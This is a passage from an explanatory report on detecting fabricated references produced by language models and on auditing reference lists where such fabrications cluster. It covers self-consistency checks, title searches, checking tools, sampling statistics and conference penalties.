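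Metadata errors could also exaggerate the benefit of recurrence. If a model words a real paper's title slightly differently in each of three runs, the software may count three separate titles that each appear once. The same errors lower the titles' match scores, so recurrence and confirmation both partly measure whether the model got the title exactly right. The figures may also include results from an easier task, in which models picked papers from a supplied list. Those papers were all real, and the models were likely to agree on many of them.

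Xu and colleagues measured recurrence with a stability score:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different titles}}{\text{total number of references}}$$

The score is the share of references that repeat a title the model has already given. Even a perfectly consistent model would not reach 1. If it wrote the same list of 30 references four times, 90 of the 120 references would be repeats, for a score of 0.75. DeepSeek had the highest averages, at 0.58 for valid references and 0.23 for invalid ones. GPT-5 had a much clearer gap, with 0.51 for valid references and 0.04 for invalid ones.

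DeepSeek's score means that nearly a quarter of its invalid references repeated an earlier invalid title. The four models with the lowest fabrication rates also had the highest stability scores for invalid references, between 0.18 and 0.23. Repetition may therefore be weaker evidence that a reference is real when the model is more accurate. Some of these repeats could be real works that the software failed to find, since a model would tend to repeat real works.

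### Samples that share the error

Samples are useful as evidence only if they don't contain the error to begin with. Suppose the fifth reference in a list is an invented paper by Lopez and Grant, and a user wants to check it. The user could take the samples in three ways:

1. **In the same conversation.** The user asks who wrote the paper and regenerates the answer five times. The names are already in the model's input, so the model will probably copy them. If it does so 95% of the time, all five answers will agree with the list in 77% of cases.
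2. **From the same list, with the fifth reference removed.** The user deletes the reference and has the model write a new fifth one several times. The model can't copy the deleted entry, but the first four references are still in its input. If two of them are also inventions credited to Lopez, the new references may name Lopez again.
3. **In a new session.** The user gives only the title. Nothing in the input points to Lopez and Grant, so the model has to rely on its training. If it names them 20% of the time, all five answers will do so in about 0.03% of cases.

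In the first case, agreement shows only that the model can copy. In the second, agreement may come from the earlier fabrications, and disagreement may mean only that there are many papers to cite. In the third, the user has a reason to trust agreement, because the model had to produce the names without seeing them.

Some evidence from other tasks supports using a new session. GPT-4 often rejected its own false claims when Zhang and colleagues presented them separately, and hiding earlier turns made models without reasoning more accurate in the running-total task. But Agrawal and colleagues used separate sessions throughout, so their results don't show how much worse the check would have done in the original conversation. Chakrabarti found lower semantic entropy after a first false claim, but that doesn't show this either, because those samples were already fresh answers to the prompt.

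Starting a new session doesn't remove errors caused by the prompt if the user pastes the same prompt again. Grok 4 pieced together most of its references on artificial intelligence from the example paper in the prompt. New samples from that prompt could contain similar fabricated references even without the earlier list in the context.

### Checking each reference in isolation

The following procedure avoids these problems by testing one reference at a time:

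1. Copy the title and nothing else. Leave out the listed authors, the other references and the original request.
2. Open a new session with search and any memory of past conversations switched off. Ask who wrote the work, and allow "I don't know" as an answer.
3. Repeat this in about five new sessions. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples ranked biographies by accuracy almost as well as 20 did.
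4. Compare the answers with one another, then with the authors in the list.
5. In further sessions, give the listed authors and year and ask for the title.
6. Do the same for every other reference, always in new sessions. If ten titles go into one message, the answer about the first becomes part of the input for the second.

The comparison with the listed authors in step 4 is needed to catch chimeric references, which attach false authors to a real title. The model may have learned the real authors and name them every time, so its answers would agree with each other and only the mismatch with the list would reveal the fabrication.

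Step 5 can catch a false title that resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions it attributed the book to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real "Introduction to Operations Research". Asked in step 5 for the title of a book by those two, it would probably give the real one. A nearly identical title is more suspicious than a completely different one, which means little because many researchers publish several papers a year.

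Testing references separately can reveal a cluster even if each test is unreliable. Suppose the test flags 75% of fabricated references and 15% of real ones, which is roughly consistent with GPT-4's results in 2023. A list of ten real references would then have a 5% chance of getting four or more flags, compared with 79% for a list of ten that includes five fabrications. Four or more flags are therefore good evidence that the list contains fabrications, though they don't show which references are false.

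This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, which is unlikely. If the topic is obscure, the model may be unable to say who wrote many of the real papers on it. If the check wrongly flags half of those papers, a list of ten real references has an 83% chance of getting four or more flags. A shared cause can make false alarms cluster much as fabrications do.

### Errors that survive the check

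More samples don't help when a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time. If a title suggests one author so strongly that the model names that person 90% of the time, three answers will all name that person in 73% of cases. With 20 samples, about 18 would do so. One of GPT-4's fabricated titles was "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", and two of its three answers named John Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory Data Analysis".

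Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy isn't suited to detecting consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data. A model can also make consistent errors when it has learned the right answer. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), whose results Chakrabarti summarises, found that models sometimes state falsehoods with high certainty in such cases.

Asking a different model can expose errors that only one model makes, but two models may have learned the same mistake. Xu and colleagues report that the wrong title for AugMix has 220 citations in Google Scholar. Any model trained on the citing papers could learn that title, and agreement between such models would only show that the title is common.

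Models from one developer may be especially likely to share errors. Naser found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of their combined titles, compared with 15–25% for most pairs of models. This overlap suggests that agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers, but it doesn't measure how often they invent the same reference, because the titles include real works.

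The opposite error is to flag a real work because the model has learned too little about it. Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-4 could produce some real titles but not their authors. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 mostly got co-authors right only for highly cited papers, so this may be common. It did better on first authors, so comparing only those would reduce false alarms but let through more fabrications like the one credited to Tukey.

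Keeping only references that recur would probably also skew a reading list further towards famous papers. The confirmed references in Naser's study already had median citation counts from 359 to more than 1,100, depending on the model, compared with 50–100 for typical papers in those fields.

Finally, a fabrication may already be online. A 2024 security paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", supposedly from an engineering education journal. Xu and colleagues found the title only in Google Scholar's citation records, which show a consistent group of researchers citing it. The volume and page numbers don't fit the journal, and Xu and colleagues suspect the citation refers to an internal or restricted paper. Whether or not the paper exists, a model that has learned the record, or can search for it, may name the same authors every time. The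 check measures how well a model has learned a reference, and a model can learn a reference to a work that doesn't exist.

### Reading the model's activity

Generating many samples is slow, so researchers have also looked for signs of error in the model's internal activity. They run a model on questions with known answers, record its activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text), and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether each answer is correct. The probe can then score a new answer without further samples.

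Farquhar and colleagues trained such a probe for comparison. It reached an area under the curve of 0.687, below the 0.790 for semantic entropy, and did even worse on kinds of questions missing from its training. Another type of probe learns to predict semantic entropy itself. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), this takes only one pass through the model but lowers precision by about 10%.

A probe that predicts semantic entropy will probably miss consistent errors, because their semantic entropy is low. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could catch some of these errors. Either type needs access to the model's activations, which commercial services usually don't provide. A probe applied while the model writes a list may also respond differently when earlier entries are fabricated, so, as with sampling, it would be safer to test each title in a new session.

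### Looking the work up

Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of the reference, not samples or activations. Unconfirmed references had fewer authors on average, and 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones. On references from models it hadn't seen in training, the classifier scored an average of 0.834. The near-matches were labeled as hallucinated in its training data, so it may have partly learned to detect metadata errors.

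| Method | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the authors three times, Agrawal and colleagues | GPT-4's references | 0.88 |
| Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues | Factual and arithmetic questions | 0.79 |
| Probe on activations, Farquhar and colleagues | Factual and arithmetic questions | 0.69 |
| Classifier on the reference's text, Naser | References from ten models | 0.83 |
| Exact title search, Agrawal and colleagues | 100 of GPT-4's references | Agreed with each expert on at least 99 |

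The first four results are areas under the curve from tests of different difficulty. Even so, none of these methods is nearly as accurate as a title search. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that consulting publication indexes would be more accurate for detection, and say they studied self-checks mainly to learn about hallucination. They call their method "impractically expensive".

Outside evidence helps with other texts too. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 sampled biographies with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the score on the harder test rose from 53 to 65.

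A title search also makes mistakes. It can fail to flag a chimeric reference with a real title, and it can fail to find a real work that no index covers. But a successful search leads to a record that a person can compare with the reference field by field, while a failed self-consistency check provides no such record. Sampling isn't much help with unindexed works either, since a model is unlikely to have learned who wrote them.

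Checking links is easier to automate, but it leaves some cases undecided. Rao and colleagues built a tool that tries each web address and, if the page is missing, looks for an archived copy. With it, the share of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Depending on the model, the tool could not classify 10–20% of the final links, often because a website blocked automated visits. In a sample of 600 such links opened in a real browser, 89% led to live pages or to pages that only blocked the software. A person still has to check whether a live page describes the work in the reference.

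## How should reference lists be audited when fabrications cluster?

A title search can usually show whether a reference is real, but an auditor still has to decide which references to look up, and that depends on the aim of the audit. A journal editor may want to clear one manuscript, a conference may want to find the affected papers among thousands, and a researcher may want to estimate what share of all references are fabricated. Clustering makes affected papers easier to find but estimates of the rate less precise.

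### Clearing one document

Suppose an editor checks $s$ randomly chosen references from a list of $m$, of which $k$ are fabricated. The chance of missing every fabrication is the number of ways to choose $s$ real references divided by the number of ways to choose any $s$:

$$P(\text{miss all}) = \frac{\binom{m-k}{s}}{\binom{m}{s}}$$

If a list of 40 references contains one fabrication, checking five of them finds it 12.5% of the time. If the list contains four, checking five finds at least one 43% of the time. In the paper on urinary surgery, where 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated, checking five would have found at least one 99% of the time.

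| Fabrications in a list of 40 | Chance of finding one with 5 checks | With 10 checks | With 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 10 | 78% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

A clean spot check therefore rules out a list with many fabrications, but not one with only a few. Denny and colleagues found at least one fabrication in 2.3% of papers at the 2026 SIGCSE Technical Symposium. If each of those papers had a single fabrication in a list of 40 references, finding five clean references would lower the chance that a paper is affected from 2.3% to 2.0%. An editor would have to check 38 of the 40 to have a 95% chance of catching a single fabrication.

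These figures assume that the editor chooses entries at random. An editor who checks titles that seem familiar will probably catch fewer fabrications, since models tend to cite famous papers correctly. Checking suspicious entries, such as recent papers by authors with generic names, may catch more than a random sample would. But the formula doesn't apply to a sample chosen that way, so if every entry checks out, it's hard to know how likely the rest of the list is to be real.

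### Finding the affected documents

Suppose 1% of the papers in a large collection are affected, and each of these has four fabrications among 40 references. An auditor with time for 400 checks could check every reference in ten papers and would find 0.1 affected papers on average. Checking one reference in each of 400 papers would find 0.4 on average, because about four of those papers would be affected and each would have a one in ten chance of revealing a fabrication. Checking the remaining references in every paper where a fabrication was found would take only about 16 more checks on average.

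Spreading the checks thinly finds four times as many affected papers because each one has four fabrications. If each had only one, both methods would find 0.1. This suggests a simple rule for large collections:

1. Check one or a few random references in as many documents as possible.
2. When a reference can't be found, have a person confirm that it is fabricated.
3. After one confirmed fabrication, check the whole list.

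Statisticians call this approach adaptive cluster sampling. Steven Thompson described it in 1990 for surveying things that are rare and clumped together, such as some plants and animals. A surveyor who finds the species in a randomly chosen plot then searches the neighbouring plots. In an audit, the neighbouring plots are the other references in the same document.

Checking the rest of a paper's references after finding a fabrication makes the sample unrepresentative, so the auditor can't simply add those checks to the total. Suppose an auditor checks one reference in each of 1,000 papers, all with lists of 40, and finds four fabrications. The auditor then checks those four papers in full and finds that they contain one, two, four and five fabrications. That makes 12 fabrications among 1,156 checked references, or 1.0%, but the best estimate of the rate is still the 0.4% from the first round.

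The second round does help estimate how many papers are affected. A paper with $k$ fabrications had a $k$ in 40 chance of being found, so it represents about $40/k$ such papers in the sample. The four papers found represent 40, 20, 10 and 8 papers, for an estimated total of 78 affected papers out of 1,000. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only four papers, but it corrects for papers with many fabrications being easier to catch. The papers the auditor caught average three fabrications each, while the estimated average for all affected papers is about two.

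If careless authors are a shared cause of the fabrications in a document, their other papers are worth checking too. İlter also suggests searching other papers for exact copies of a chimeric reference. Its combination of title, authors and identifier is so unusual that a second paper with the same combination probably copied it.

### Estimating a rate

References from the same document tend to be alike, so each extra one adds less information than a reference from a new document. The design effect measures this loss. It is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

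$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of references checked per document and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. In the earlier example with one familiar and one less familiar topic, $\rho$ was 0.086 before rounding. With that value, checking 40 references in each of 250 papers gives a design effect of 4.35, so the 10,000 references provide about as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

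| Sample of 10,000 references | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent references |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from each of 250 papers | 4.35 | 2,300 |
| 10 from each of 1,000 papers | 1.77 | 5,600 |
| 5 from each of 2,000 papers | 1.34 | 7,400 |
| 1 from each of 10,000 papers | 1 | 10,000 |

One reference per paper is the most efficient choice only if obtaining another paper costs nothing. If a new paper costs as much as $c$ reference checks, the best number to take from each is about

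$$\sqrt{c \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.086 and $c$ at 4, this is six or seven references per paper. Checking at least two from each paper also lets the auditor estimate $\rho$ from how often two from the same paper are both fabricated.

Even a small correlation between references in the same list matters when lists are long. In İlter's 50 surveys, if one reference was fabricated, the others in its list were fabricated about 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.14% of references overall. The intraclass correlation is therefore only about 0.014. But the surveys average about 180 references each, and some have far more, so the design effect is nearly 5.

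İlter gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.25% for the fabrication rate, using a formula that treats all 9,012 references as independent. Dividing the sample size by a design effect of 5, to allow for clustering, widens the interval to about 0.05% to 0.45%. This interval is still rough because two papers contain most of the fabrications. In audits of millions of papers, sampling error is small whatever the design effect, and matching errors are a much bigger concern.

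### When sampling is unnecessary

Software can now cheaply check whether every reference exists. Russinovich and colleagues report that their tool, RefChecker, cost about 4 US cents per paper in a scan of one conference. At that price, scanning all 5,290 papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025 would cost about 210 dollars. According to Russinovich's documentation for *RefChecker*, the tool searches five databases, then has a language model search the web for references that still look false. If the model finds a more likely source, the software compares the reference with that source before classifying the error.

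The Decoder reports that *CiteAudit* offers a web application that checks up to 500 references a day for free, enough for a single author to check a dozen lists of 40. When the software can read a list, it therefore makes little sense to check only a sample of its references for existence.

Checking flagged references by hand costs much more than running the software. Suppose a tool wrongly flags one reference per paper, and someone paid $30 an hour needs five minutes to clear it. That adds $2.50 per paper, about sixty times the price of the scan.

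Sampling is still useful for checking whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, because someone has to read at least part of each source. At ten minutes each, a list of 40 would take nearly seven hours. Tay mentions a tool, SemanticCite, that uses the full text to sort citations into supported, partially supported, unsupported and uncertain, but warns that no method can guarantee that a summary is faithful to its source. An auditor could have a person read the sources for two random citations per paper, then read more if either source doesn't support its claim.

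### Errors in the tools

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. They classed 33 as problematic, a category that includes metadata errors as well as fabrications.

| Tool | Problem references flagged, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
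| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged about three quarters of both the sound and the problem references, which is no better than chance. It takes either a bibliography file or a paper in the ACL conference's format as input, so the test documents may not have suited it.

These error rates probably don't apply to audits of fabrication alone. When Russinovich and colleagues ran RefChecker on conference papers, usually less than 1% of references counted as hallucinated. That would be impossible if the tool classed half of all real references as hallucinated. They defined hallucination narrowly, whereas the test seems to count milder warnings too. The 104 test references also came from only three documents, one of which had 26 of the 33 problems, so they provide much less information than 104 independent references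 would.

When fabrications are rare, even a good tool can produce mostly false alarms. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search services, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking tool. The tool flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works. Three had no DOI, so the tool had to rely on the title.

Failed lookups also cause false alarms, sometimes in large groups. In Rao and colleagues' study of web addresses, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links pointed to Reddit, which limits automated visits. The researchers opened a sample by hand and counted the Reddit links as working. Had they counted them as dead, the model's failure rate would have been 26.7% instead of 8.5%. İlter's second audit avoids such errors by recording failed lookups as "not checked" instead of "not found".

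Tools also miss fabrications. İlter's software listed 49 candidates after its first pass, but these included only five of the thirteen fabrications. It had classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Comparing authors flagged 67 references whose titles resembled a real work's but whose authors differed, and only two of the nine chimeric references were among them. In several cases the title had changed so much that the search didn't find the original.

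İlter found the rest by judging 326 doubtful references by hand, about 25 for every fabrication. Checking the whole list after the first hit could have been a useful safeguard. If the software had led to one confirmed fabrication in each of the two worst surveys, checking both lists would have meant reading 530 references and would have exposed eleven of the thirteen fabrications.

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis proposes that authors embed the official record for each DOI in the PDF, so that software can compare it with the registration agency's copy and with the printed reference. The comparison with the printed reference should catch chimeric references that carry a real work's DOI. People would then need to check only the works without a DOI. But Spinellis thinks many citations are mainly for show, and so doubts that such policing is worthwhile and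 would prefer conferences to require fewer references.

### What happens after one confirmed fabrication

Some organisations that impose penalties have people confirm what software finds. ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, used software to check the references in submissions, but the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee groups of submissions, reviewed the flagged references first, and then the program chairs checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged submission. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed fabrication without further review, but the authors could appeal.

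ACL checked the papers it had accepted for 2026 and found that more than 100 of them cited works that don't exist. Experts confirmed the cases, and the conference withdrew the acceptances. It later required the affected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

GPTZero, which supplies the software, says EMNLP plans to check every reference in every submission. Senior committee members will examine the flagged entries. A paper with any unverifiable reference may be rejected, and its authors may be unable to submit to the conference in 2026 and 2027. But a reference can be unverifiable without being fabricated. Of the 326 references that İlter judged by hand, 19 were real works missing from the databases, and four remained unresolved. A careful author could easily cite one of these.

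arXiv suspends authors for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a fabricated reference. As CERN Courier (2026) reports, the server uses software to find suspect papers and also accepts complaints from readers. All co-authors are normally responsible, unless someone added them without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and penalise the member who posted it.

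arXiv's representatives describe the conditions after the year slightly differently. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that this applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three such papers.

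Other policies leave more room for judgement. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* warns that a "substantial falsehood" from a language model might lead to rejection, but doesn't name fabricated references as an example. NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets hold authors responsible for verifying their citations. After GPTZero published its list of affected papers from 2025, the NeurIPS board said that such errors did not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

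Strict rules may be hard to enforce. Times Higher Education reported this view of the arXiv ban under the headline *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past arXiv's moderators. But their data ended in August 2025, before the ban, and moderators weren't systematically auditing reference lists, so better software could catch more of these citations.

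### Is one fabricated reference enough?

Dietterich's reasoning, as quoted by 404 Media, is that unchecked AI output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". A fabricated reference is good evidence that no author checked that entry in the final version. The rule is based on the assumption that authors who skip this check have probably skipped others, including checks on results that readers can't easily verify.

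Zhao and colleagues found some support for this. In papers with unmatched entries, the real references were more skewed towards productive and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers without such entries. Fabricated references have the same bias, so a language model may have suggested many of the real ones too. The citing authors may not have read those references, so it is worth checking whether they support the claims they are cited for.

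The evidence about the rest of the text is weaker. GPTZero estimated that about half of the NeurIPS papers with fabricated references were AI-generated or used AI heavily (Fortune, 2026). But AI detectors make mistakes, and a paper that used AI heavily can still have sound results.

The main objection is that most affected papers have only one or two fabrications (91% in the biomedical audit). A lone fabrication can have an innocent cause. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a friend who gave a language model a correct reference list just before a deadline and asked it to fix the formatting. The model added a non-existent paper, listing the friend and several renowned researchers as its authors. The friend had checked the references before the reformatting but not after it.

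A cluster of fabricated references is usually much stronger evidence of carelessness than a single fabrication. An example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose 90% of authors check their references, but 1% of these authors let in one fabrication through a late formatting error. The other 10% check nothing, and each of their 40 references has an independent 5% chance of being fabricated. Careful authors would then write about a quarter of the papers with exactly one fabrication, but none of those with four or more.

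Rules that penalise a single fabrication are also more likely to penalise papers with long reference lists. If careful authors let through one fabrication per 1,000 references, a paper with 40 references has a 4% chance of containing at least one, while a survey with 300 has a 26% chance.

Jessica still favours strict rules and argues that the number of fabricated references doesn't matter, just as it wouldn't matter how many experimental results an author had made up. On this view, tolerating honest mistakes tempts authors to keep taking risks. Waiting for a cluster before acting would also let most cases through.

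It seems fairer to check the rest of the list after one fabrication, which takes little effort, but let the penalty depend on what the check finds. A single fabrication in an otherwise sound list could lead to a correction and a warning, while a cluster would justify rejection. This would weaken the deterrent a little, but authors would still know that one fabrication leads to a full check.

If one fabrication is enough to reject a paper, the chairs have no reason to check the rest of its references. Neither ICLR's account of its 2026 review process nor ACL's statement gives the number of fabrications per paper, so researchers can't use them to measure clustering. The authors may not learn about the other fabrications. If they delete only the reference that the chairs identified and submit the paper elsewhere, the others will still be in it.
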